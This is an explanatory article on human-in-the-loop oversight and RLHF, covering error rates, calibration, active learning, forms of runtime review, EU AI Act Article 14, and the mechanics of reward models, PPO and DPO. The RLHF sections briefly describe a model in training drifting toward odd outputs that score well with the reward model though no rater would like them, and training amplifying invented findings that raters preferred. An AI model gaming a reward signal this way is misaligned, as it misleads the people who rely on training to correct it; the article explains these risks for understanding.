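# Human-in-the-Loop Systems and RLHF: How Each Reduces Machine Errors

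## Model errors and the two points at which people can act on them

In a human-in-the-loop (HITL) system, human judgement helps train a machine-learning model or determine how its outputs take effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which people compare a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind those people prefer. A radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan does rather different work from a contractor who ranks chatbot answers for a training set, though people often name HITL and RLHF together as remedies for machine mistakes.

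### Models, parameters, training and operation

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a chest scan into "nodule" or "no nodule", or a question into a paragraph of text. Engineers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, but they build a model as a network of small processing units and train it on examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, explains. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the network gets training examples wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The weights, with some other adjustable numbers, are the model's parameters. Kimi K3, a language model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with an estimated 50 billion active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open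 Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, a news roundup from DeepLearning.AI. There is usually no line of code in such a model that contains a mistaken rule and that an engineer could remove, so the ordinary way to change the model's behaviour is more training.

A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text by processing a very large collection of it. Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce false statements, and RLHF is part of this stage. The finished model then goes into operation, where people give it new inputs and use its outputs.

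In operation the parameters normally stay where training left them. A user who points out a wrong date to a chatbot may well receive an apology and the right date, but the correction has only joined the text from which the model computes its replies in that conversation. The next user's question meets the same parameters and quite possibly produces the same wrong date. (Some systems do go on learning in use. They are the exception.)

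### What counts as an error

An error is an output that disagrees with a standard independent of the model, such as a biopsy, a court record, a sum worked by hand, or the joint verdict of two specialists who have not seen the output. Independence matters because if a reviewer's approval were the standard, a reviewer who approved everything would reduce the error rate to zero. The model error rate is therefore the share of a model's outputs that are wrong by an independent standard, before any review.

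Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the idea a formal shape. They take all the plausible texts that a model could produce and split them into a valid set V and an error set E. The error rate is the probability that a text x drawn from the model falls into the error set:

err = Pr[x ∈ E]

E includes both a misspelt greeting and a false birthday for a real person. The formula gives both errors the same weight, which is a weakness of any single error rate.

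A single error rate can hide a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort 1,000 referral letters. The model labels each letter urgent or routine and summarizes its main finding in one line. Two specialists then read every letter without seeing the model's output, and judge 100 urgent and 900 routine.

| Output | Letters | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letter labelled urgent, summary accurate | 76 | None |
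| Routine letter labelled routine, summary accurate | 844 | None |
| Routine letter labelled urgent | 45 | False positive |
| Urgent letter labelled routine | 20 | False negative |
| Right label, but the summary reports a finding that is not in the letter | 15 (4 urgent, 11 routine) | Fabricated content |

The model error rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, but the model failed to mark 20 of the 100 urgent cases (the false negatives). A program that labelled every letter routine would have an error rate of only 10% and would miss all 100. A doctor who reads only the 125 letters that the model labelled urgent will see all 45 false positives and 4 of the fabricated findings, but none of the 20 false negatives.

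Fabricated content is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. Some hallucinations contradict the user's prompt and others contradict the outside world, and the two kinds have to be checked differently. Someone can find an invented finding in a referral summary by comparing the summary with the letter, but a false birthday has to be checked against a source outside the prompt.

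Kalai and colleagues attribute some model errors to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling is regular, but birthdays are arbitrary, and a birthday that appears in only one obituary is hard to learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. This result applies only to models that have had no further training, and it assumes that the model does not decline to answer.

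When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy and error rate no longer add up to 100%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come out ahead, but the newer model is clearly better for a workplace where a person can take over the unanswered questions, because wrong answers are harder to spot than abstentions. Some test-makers account for this in their scoring. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that rewards correct answers, deducts points for hallucinations and does not penalize refusals.

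### Confidence and calibration

Many models can attach a confidence figure to an answer, either when a user asks for one or from probabilities the program computes internally. The figure is useful to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident. Calibration should hold at every level of confidence, not just on average. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on.

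Calibration differs from accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

By this standard, language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models estimated a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that the estimate was within a certain number of years of the truth. With a margin of one year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the models were underconfident, with average confidence of 80.5% and a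 true probability of 92.0%.

This pattern makes it harder to use confidence to decide which outputs a person should check. Suppose the hospital sends every letter below 70% confidence to a doctor. If the model is most overconfident on the hardest letters, its confidence will too often be above 70% when it gets them wrong, and no doctor will read those letters.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It measured them by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and at 90% confidence a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer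 who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would have scored 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference between the top two models too small to show in three decimal places. The Brier score also reflects more than calibration. The honest guesser is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.1875, because its confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the best and worst models is the firmer result. It means a hospital cannot assume that a model's confidence figures will identify the doubtful letters, and has to test the model it plans to use.

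### Changing the model and changing an output

People can act on errors at two points. They can change the model, which shifts its error rate on all future cases, or they can change a single output, which corrects that case but leaves the model unchanged. RLHF is the main example of changing the model. It uses human raters' judgements as training data, adjusting the model's parameters to favour outputs the raters judged better. The main example of changing an output is runtime review, in which a reviewer checks an output before it takes effect and can change or stop it.

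In the hospital example, suppose a reviewer catches one of the 20 urgent letters in the routine pile. That patient gets an earlier appointment and the batch contains 79 errors instead of 80, but the model will still make about 80 errors on the next thousand letters. Suppose instead that further training lowers the error rate from 8% to 6%. This doesn't correct the letters already filed, but the model should make about 60 errors on the next thousand, and on every thousand after that as long as the letters stay similar. Review also takes a person's time for each letter she reads, while a single round of training applies to all the letters that follow.

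The 60 remaining errors may include letters that the old model got right, because training changes parameters that all outputs share. Training can also change properties that nobody meant to change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes post-training procedures that lower the hallucination rate but worsen calibration, so that fewer answers are wrong and the confidence figures are a less reliable guide to which ones. By contrast, a reviewer's correction affects only the output she is reviewing, though it can introduce an error there if she overrules a right answer.

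The boundary between the two is slightly blurred. A developer can leave the parameters alone and rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed several language models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023). Since new instructions affect every later case, this section counts them as a change to the model. Reviewers' corrections can also change the model, but only if someone stores them and later trains the model on them.

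Many developers act at both points. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The time available for runtime review depends on how quickly an output takes effect. Someone can check a draft letter before signing it, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions on their own, give people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

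### Correct and preferred

Some outputs have no agreed standard of correctness. Two readers may disagree about which of two condolence letters has the better tone, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy or court record to settle the question. A developer can count how many people prefer each letter and train a model to write more like the popular one, but that would not mean the model makes fewer errors, because an error is a departure from a standard that is independent of people's preferences. The distinction matters for RLHF in particular because RLHF uses preferences as its training signal even when such a standard exists.

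Hosking and colleagues tested how far people's preferences differ from correctness, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some online crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, while others scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained also lowered it, but by much less.

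The crowdworkers' error marks were unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves, they found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had, and the difference was larger for texts in an assertive style. The models date from 2023 and the researchers' own reading served as the expert standard, so the exact sizes may not carry over to current systems. The crowdworkers missed factual errors because these take more effort to check than a refusal, which is visible at a glance, and that probably still holds for current systems.

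Preferences are still somewhat useful as a guide to correctness. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that other researchers have shown to reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters can recognise those falsehoods without looking anything up, which is presumably harder when the error is a wrong title for a stranger's dissertation.

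## What "human in the loop" means

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off and measures again, without anyone's help. A pilot who reads the instruments and moves the controls is part of such a loop. The phrase goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a report for NASA, divided control systems into those with and without a human in the loop, according to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026). Since then people have applied the phrase to so many kinds of work that readers can no longer tell from it what the human does.

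### Three origins

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the current use of "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the human is an operator who has to prevent harm. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, describe the division of labour behind the "co-pilot" metaphor. The pilot makes the critical decisions, gives tasks to the co-pilot and takes them back, and is ultimately responsible for the flight. This arrangement assumes that the pilot understands the whole flight better than the co-pilot does. A doctor who sees only a model's one-line summary of a referral letter doesn't have that advantage until she reads the letter herself.

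With weapons, the human's main task is to authorize the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. The US Defense Department called the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC).

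Authorization makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which a large, slow aircraft identifies itself as civilian while on what looks like a hostile approach. The enemy has faked such signals before, and there is little time to decide. The system has the data behind the identification but the user does not, so the user, who would be blamed for a mistake, has almost no way to find one.

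In machine learning, the human supplies the examples or judgements that a model learns from. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) counts workers who label training data as a simple case of humans in the loop, along with anyone who marks an email as spam. The labellers aren't supervising a machine and may never see the finished model.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that all this now falls to one person, the user of an AI agent. For example, the agent may ask the user for approval before it deletes a file. The user's click is supposed to prevent harm and authorize the action, and the developer may also use it as training data. They accordingly define HITL broadly, as an approach to development and deployment in which people actively take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating outputs, making decisions or labelling data.

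### Who controls the learning

A survey by Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues sorts human-in-the-loop machine learning methods by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system has control and picks the examples that a person will label. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system work more closely, with the person supplying information in small amounts, seeing how it changes the model and responding. In machine teaching, a human expert has control and decides what knowledge to pass on to the model.

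The hospital from the earlier example could use any of these. In active learning, a program might send a specialist twenty letters each Friday, chosen because they are hardest for it to label. In interactive machine learning, she might relabel one letter, watch the model's labels change across the pile, and then look for a letter that is newly mislabeled. In machine teaching, she might notice that the model confuses new chest pain with long-standing chest pain, and put together fifty letters that differ mainly in that respect.

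*A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) classifies by stage instead. In its scheme, interactive machine learning covers training and refining a model, whereas human-in-the-loop machine learning covers every step, including data preparation. The review describes an image-restoration project by Weber and colleagues in which a person repeatedly guided a neural network and supplied meaning missing from the damaged picture. The guided version did better than the same method without guidance on two measures of image quality, which is reasonable evidence that the person helped.

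The boundaries between active learning, interactive machine learning and machine teaching are not firm. Maadi and colleagues classify an early project as interactive machine learning, but domain experts built the classifiers themselves and had so much control that machine teaching would fit at least as well. *Society-in-the-Loop* treats the spam button as part of an active learning system, although the user, not the system, chooses which message to mark.

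### One cycle of active learning

Suppose the hospital now wants its model to sort letters as urgent, soon or routine. It has 500 labeled letters and 20,000 unlabeled ones, and no specialist has time to label them all. An active-learning cycle would run as follows.

1. Engineers train the model on the 500 labelled letters.
2. The model computes a probability for each class for every unlabelled letter.
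3. A selection rule uses these probabilities to pick a batch of letters.
4. A specialist reads the letters in the batch and labels them, preferably without seeing the model's guesses.
5. The engineers add the new labels to the training set and train the model again. The cycle then returns to step 2, and stops when the specialist's hours run out or when accuracy on a separate set of labelled letters no longer improves.

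A common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the letters whose class the model is least sure of. There are several ways to measure this. Least confidence is 1 minus the highest class probability. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. With three classes, it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Three invented letters show how the measures compare.

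| Letter | Urgent | Soon | Routine | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

If the specialist has time to label only one letter, least confidence and entropy both select C, while margin selects B. The model gives "routine" a very low probability for B, so labeling B mostly helps it distinguish "urgent" from "soon". For C, the model is uncertain across all the categories. Which label is more useful depends on what the hospital needs, and engineers usually decide by trying both approaches.

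All three measures pass over A. If A is actually routine, the model is confidently wrong, and uncertainty sampling will probably leave A unlabelled. This weakness is serious because language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. One remedy is to add some randomly chosen letters to each batch.

Maadi and colleagues describe a study by Feder and colleagues, who looked for demographic traits in clinical notes. People relabelled some of the notes by hand over repeated rounds, and the researchers retrained their neural networks on the results. These networks did better than older, simpler methods (random forests, naïve Bayes and logistic regression), but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the relabelling from the effect of using neural networks.

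The hospital could also use these probabilities once the model is running, by sending letters such as C to a doctor, who would decide what happens to the patient.

### The person's place in operation

That arrangement is called deferral, and it is one of several ways to involve a person once a system is in use. These ways differ mainly in whether an output has to wait for that person.

| Form | What the person does | When an output takes effect |
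|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | Accepts or rejects it | After acceptance |
| Correction | Edits it | After the edit |
| Deferral | Decides the cases that the system hands over | At once, for the cases that the system keeps |
| Monitoring ("on the loop") | Watches the system work, with power to intervene | At once, unless the person intervenes first |
| Setting aims and reviewing totals ("over the loop") | Fixes targets and limits, and reads summary figures | At once |

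In the strict sense, a human-in-the-loop system takes no action without a human's approval. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the term this way and recommends such systems for separate actions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory. On-the-loop supervision is for cases where a human may be too slow and need not approve every decision. The paper also describes out-of-the-loop systems, which may suit situations where regular contact with an operator is impossible. In medicine, a doctor has time to approve a referral letter, but not each change made by a device that adjusts a drug dose every second.

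In the first hospital example, the model processed 1,000 letters and made 80 errors: 45 false alarms, 20 missed urgent letters and 15 correctly labelled letters with an invented finding in the summary. A doctor who approves or corrects each output has a chance to catch all 80. Under deferral, she can catch only the errors in the letters that reach her. A supervisor who monitors the system might stop it if the number of letters labelled urgent suddenly fell by half, but would be unlikely to notice one mislabelled letter.

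Someone who reviews only totals could be misled. The model labelled 125 letters urgent (80 rightly and 45 wrongly) when 100 were, so from the monthly figures it would seem to err on the side of caution. The reviewer would not see that 20 urgent letters were in the routine pile, because the 45 false alarms more than offset them in the total.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the whole vocabulary is no longer useful. His main example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, including steering and switching the cruise control on and off, but the same driver doing the same things is on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance. He also objects that the term sets no minimum level of involvement and draws attention away from the people who shaped the system earlier. He wants the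 Defense Department to judge its targeting systems by "meaningful human control" instead, which the department could establish by various means and at different stages of a system's development and use.

His point about where to draw the loop applies to the hospital too. A doctor who reads only the letters labelled urgent is in the loop for 125 of the 1,000 outputs. To count errors, though, it is enough to say which outputs she sees, what she can do about them, and whether she sees them in time.

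### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists them. The requirement is in Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which puts the system on the market, has to supply it in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

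- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

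An overseer must be able to do all these things, but the list does not require anyone to look at each output before it takes effect. The power to "reverse" an output suggests that some outputs will already have taken effect.

Paragraph 5 of the same article does require a check of individual outputs in one field, remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The paragraph imposes this check "in addition" to the general measures, which would make little sense if those measures already included a check of every output.

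A lawyer could reply that oversight must be effective and proportionate to the risk, and that some irreversible decisions require case-by-case review. That seems right, but the duty to review each case would then come from the risks of the particular use. For a less dangerous system, an overseer could quite possibly meet Article 14 with a good display and a stop button, and if the overseer never intervened, all of the system's errors would go through.

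Article 14's effect on error rates will therefore depend on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but finding out how many wrong outputs the overseers catch requires testing them on outputs known to be wrong.

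None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

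Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in mid-2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 14 unless the design changes significantly.

### Three borderline cases

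Definitions of HITL differ most over whether to count people who are only marginally involved, such as a clerk who approves every output without reading it, an auditor who examines a random 1% of decisions after they have taken effect, or an annotator who labels a dataset once, before training.

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines HITL as a set of human oversight mechanisms on systems running AI models. Maadi and colleagues say that human-in-the-loop machine learning lets users change a model's results by applying human skill and expertise.

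| Definition | Clerk | Auditor | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a human's approval (aerospace) | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight mechanisms on a running system | Yes, in form | Yes | No |
| Human skill changes the model's results (Maadi and colleagues) | No | Only if the findings lead to changes | Yes |
| People actively give feedback, validate, decide or label (Mitchell and colleagues) | Doubtful, since the clerk is hardly active | Yes, if the findings go back as feedback | Yes |

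The clerk is in the loop under the strictest of these definitions but makes no difference to the error rate. If the model gets 80 letters wrong, all 80 go out with the clerk's approval. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* describes how a conscientious person might end up like this. A user choosing from a ranked list studies it the first few times, but starts to pick the top option automatically if it is usually right. This happens sooner when time is short. The case is imagined, though researchers have since measured inattentive approval. Human Rights Watch addressed a similar problem by classing a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

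The auditor does exercise judgement, but too late to change the decisions in the sample. He reads ten of the 1,000 letters, and with an error rate of 8% he can expect to find 0.8 errors. There is a 43% chance that none of the ten contains an error. After a hundred such batches he will have read 1,000 letters and found about 80 errors, which gives the hospital a good estimate of its error rate. That estimate is valuable because it may lead the hospital to retrain the model or bring in a reviewer, but the errors continue as before until somebody acts on it.

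Whether the annotator counts as a human in the loop depends on whether the loop includes training. Her labels influence every output the model produces, probably more than any reviewer could. But in plain labelling she receives nothing back from the model, so a purist might say there is no loop. Active learning clearly has one, because the model's probabilities determine which letters she labels next. *Society-in-the-Loop* still counts plain labelling as human in the loop, as do Mitchell and colleagues.

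### Human input to training and runtime review

*Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks* (2020) uses "human-in-the-loop" for human involvement both during training and after deployment. The paper presents a system that finds guns in images, and considers two additions to stop it from making decisions on its own. During training, a supervisor would check and correct the system's decisions, which would expose common mistakes and give the network a stronger signal to learn from. This would change the model itself. After deployment, an overseer would validate the outputs and be accountable for the final decision, but each intervention would change only a single output.

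The supervisor provides human input to training. In this sense, HITL covers any arrangement in which a model learns from people's labels, corrections or comparisons, whoever controls the learning. It includes the annotator, and also the auditor if engineers train the model on his findings.

The overseer's work is runtime review. Approval and correction count as runtime review if the person actually checks the output, which rules out the clerk. Deferral can include runtime review of the cases the system hands over, if the doctor sees the model's suggestion before she decides. A person on the loop is a reviewer only when she can examine a particular output in time to stop it, and a person over the loop is not a reviewer. RLHF may count as human input to training.

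## How RLHF works and which errors it reduces

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognize a good output more easily than define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, so somebody has to write a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward. A simple rule often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. A person could score every attempt instead, but the program may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a second model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward.

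### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and usually picked the better clip within five seconds. They judged less than 1% of what the program did. The program learned most of the tasks with five hours of human time or less. It learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to describe in a reward rule, with about an hour.

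*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. Such models are usually trained to make human-written text as probable as possible. The paper points out that this objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as a made-up fact, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. A person comparing two summaries can make that distinction.

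The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Raters also scored accuracy, meaning how well the post supported the summary's statements. The feedback-trained models did better on this too, although their biggest gain was in how much of the post they covered. Some of the preference was for longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage of feedback over imitation in a larger pair of models.

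Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended RLHF from one task to almost anything a customer might type (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed from them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The InstructGPT pipeline began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually attempted the task, and its outputs were good enough to be worth comparing.

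The researchers then collected preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons, which takes a prompt and an output and computes one number, the reward. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose judgements they had been trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared. But the models were wrong on more than a quarter of pairs, so their prediction for any one pair is only a rough guide.

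### Turning comparisons into a reward

Raters supply choices, and the training needs numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other.

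Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of a referral letter rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first summary. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is −log of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the first summary, the loss is 0.31. If she chose the second, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment is larger.

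Only the difference between rewards matters. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 73%, so no reward threshold marks an output as correct. If both summaries contain an invented finding, the one raters prefer still gets the higher reward.

The formula also overestimates how reliable raters are. With a reward difference of 5, it predicts that they choose the better output more than 99% of the time, but people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

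### Optimizing the model, with a penalty for drift

In the last stage of the InstructGPT pipeline, the model answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read these answers, so a limited amount of human judgement could guide the training on all of them.

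It is also a risk, because the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on. A model that drifts far enough may find strange outputs that score well and that no rater would like. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is a prompt and y is an output.
- π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning.
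- r(x, y) is the reward, and E[r(x, y)] is its average over the prompts and over the outputs that π produces for them.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.
- β sets the price of drifting. A large β keeps the model near its starting point.

Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty a further purpose, which is to stop the model from collapsing into a single kind of answer.

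This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward / β). It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of the products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. An invented example with three possible outputs shows the effect.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
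|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 1.2 | 30% | 56.2% | 78.3% | 96.5% |
| Summary with an invented finding | 0.2 | 60% | 41.3% | 21.2% | 3.5% |
| Refusal to summarize | −0.8 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The starting model usually invents a finding, and training on this reward makes that rare. But suppose the raters did not check the letter and preferred the summary with the invented finding because it seemed more thorough, so that the first two rewards were swapped. With β at 0.5, training would then raise the probability of the invented finding from 60% to 93%. The objective and its solution contain no term for truth, so truth affects the result only through the raters' choices.

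Real training only approximates this solution, because the parameters are shared across all prompts and the algorithm stops after a limited number of steps.

### Direct preference optimization

PPO is awkward to run. It needs four models working together, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025): the model in training, the starting model, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, known as DPO, starts by solving the formula for the best model for the reward instead:

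r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

So any model can be treated as the best one for some reward, and that reward can be computed from the model's own probabilities. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to calculate. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels:

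P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

DPO adjusts the language model's parameters directly so that this formula gives a high probability to the choices in the preference data. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the other, the formula gives a two-in-three probability that a rater prefers the first. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

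In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarization and dialogue. The two methods share an optimum in theory but can differ in practice. According to the 2025 survey, DPO is especially prone to favouring long answers, and wrong labels in the preference data can distort the result because no separately trained reward model smooths them out. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as free of reinforcement learning, so "preference training" is a convenient name for PPO and DPO together.

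### InstructGPT's effect on errors

The InstructGPT experiment is old, and its error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. It is still useful as an unusually detailed account of which errors changed.

Contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. An InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters also did better in these comparisons than the full-size GPT-3. The comparisons measured preference, and a preferred answer may still be wrong.

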